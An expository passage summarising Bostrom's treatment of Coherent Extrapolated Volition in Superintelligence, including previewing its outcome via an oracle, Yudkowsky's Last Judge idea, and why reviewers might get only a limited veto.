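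Häggström thought CEV was the option Bostrom seemed "most inclined to tentatively endorse", which is about as strong a claim as the book supports. Bostrom never told designers to choose CEV, and near the end of the chapter he wrote of implementing "CEV or some other indirectly specified goal content". He had also warned in the preface that many points in the book were probably wrong. He was much more definite that designers should not try to write down the final values themselves, and that they should aim for a reliable design before a perfect one. He hoped that different versions of CEV would lead to the same good future, or at least that many of the possible futures would be good enough.

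Bostrom also thought it prudent, on balance, to preview the result before running CEV. Designers could build an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, and ask it what their version of CEV would do. It could show them pictures of the future, statistics on well-being and the life stories of a few representative people. This develops Yudkowsky's idea of a Last Judge. A preview would reveal a strange outcome, such as watermelons on everyone's feet, but the reviewers would still have to decide whether it was a bug or moral progress.

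A preview would also endanger the agreement between the Taliban member and the Humanist, who accept CEV because each expects to win. Once they had seen the result, the loser would have a reason to fight. A sponsor who had agreed to moral rightness might lose their resolve on seeing the sacrifices it required. And if reviewers could repeatedly request changes to the proposed future, they would probably end up with one that suited their present tastes, which indirect normativity was supposed to prevent. Bostrom therefore suggested giving the reviewer only a simple veto, with the whole project ending after a few vetoes.
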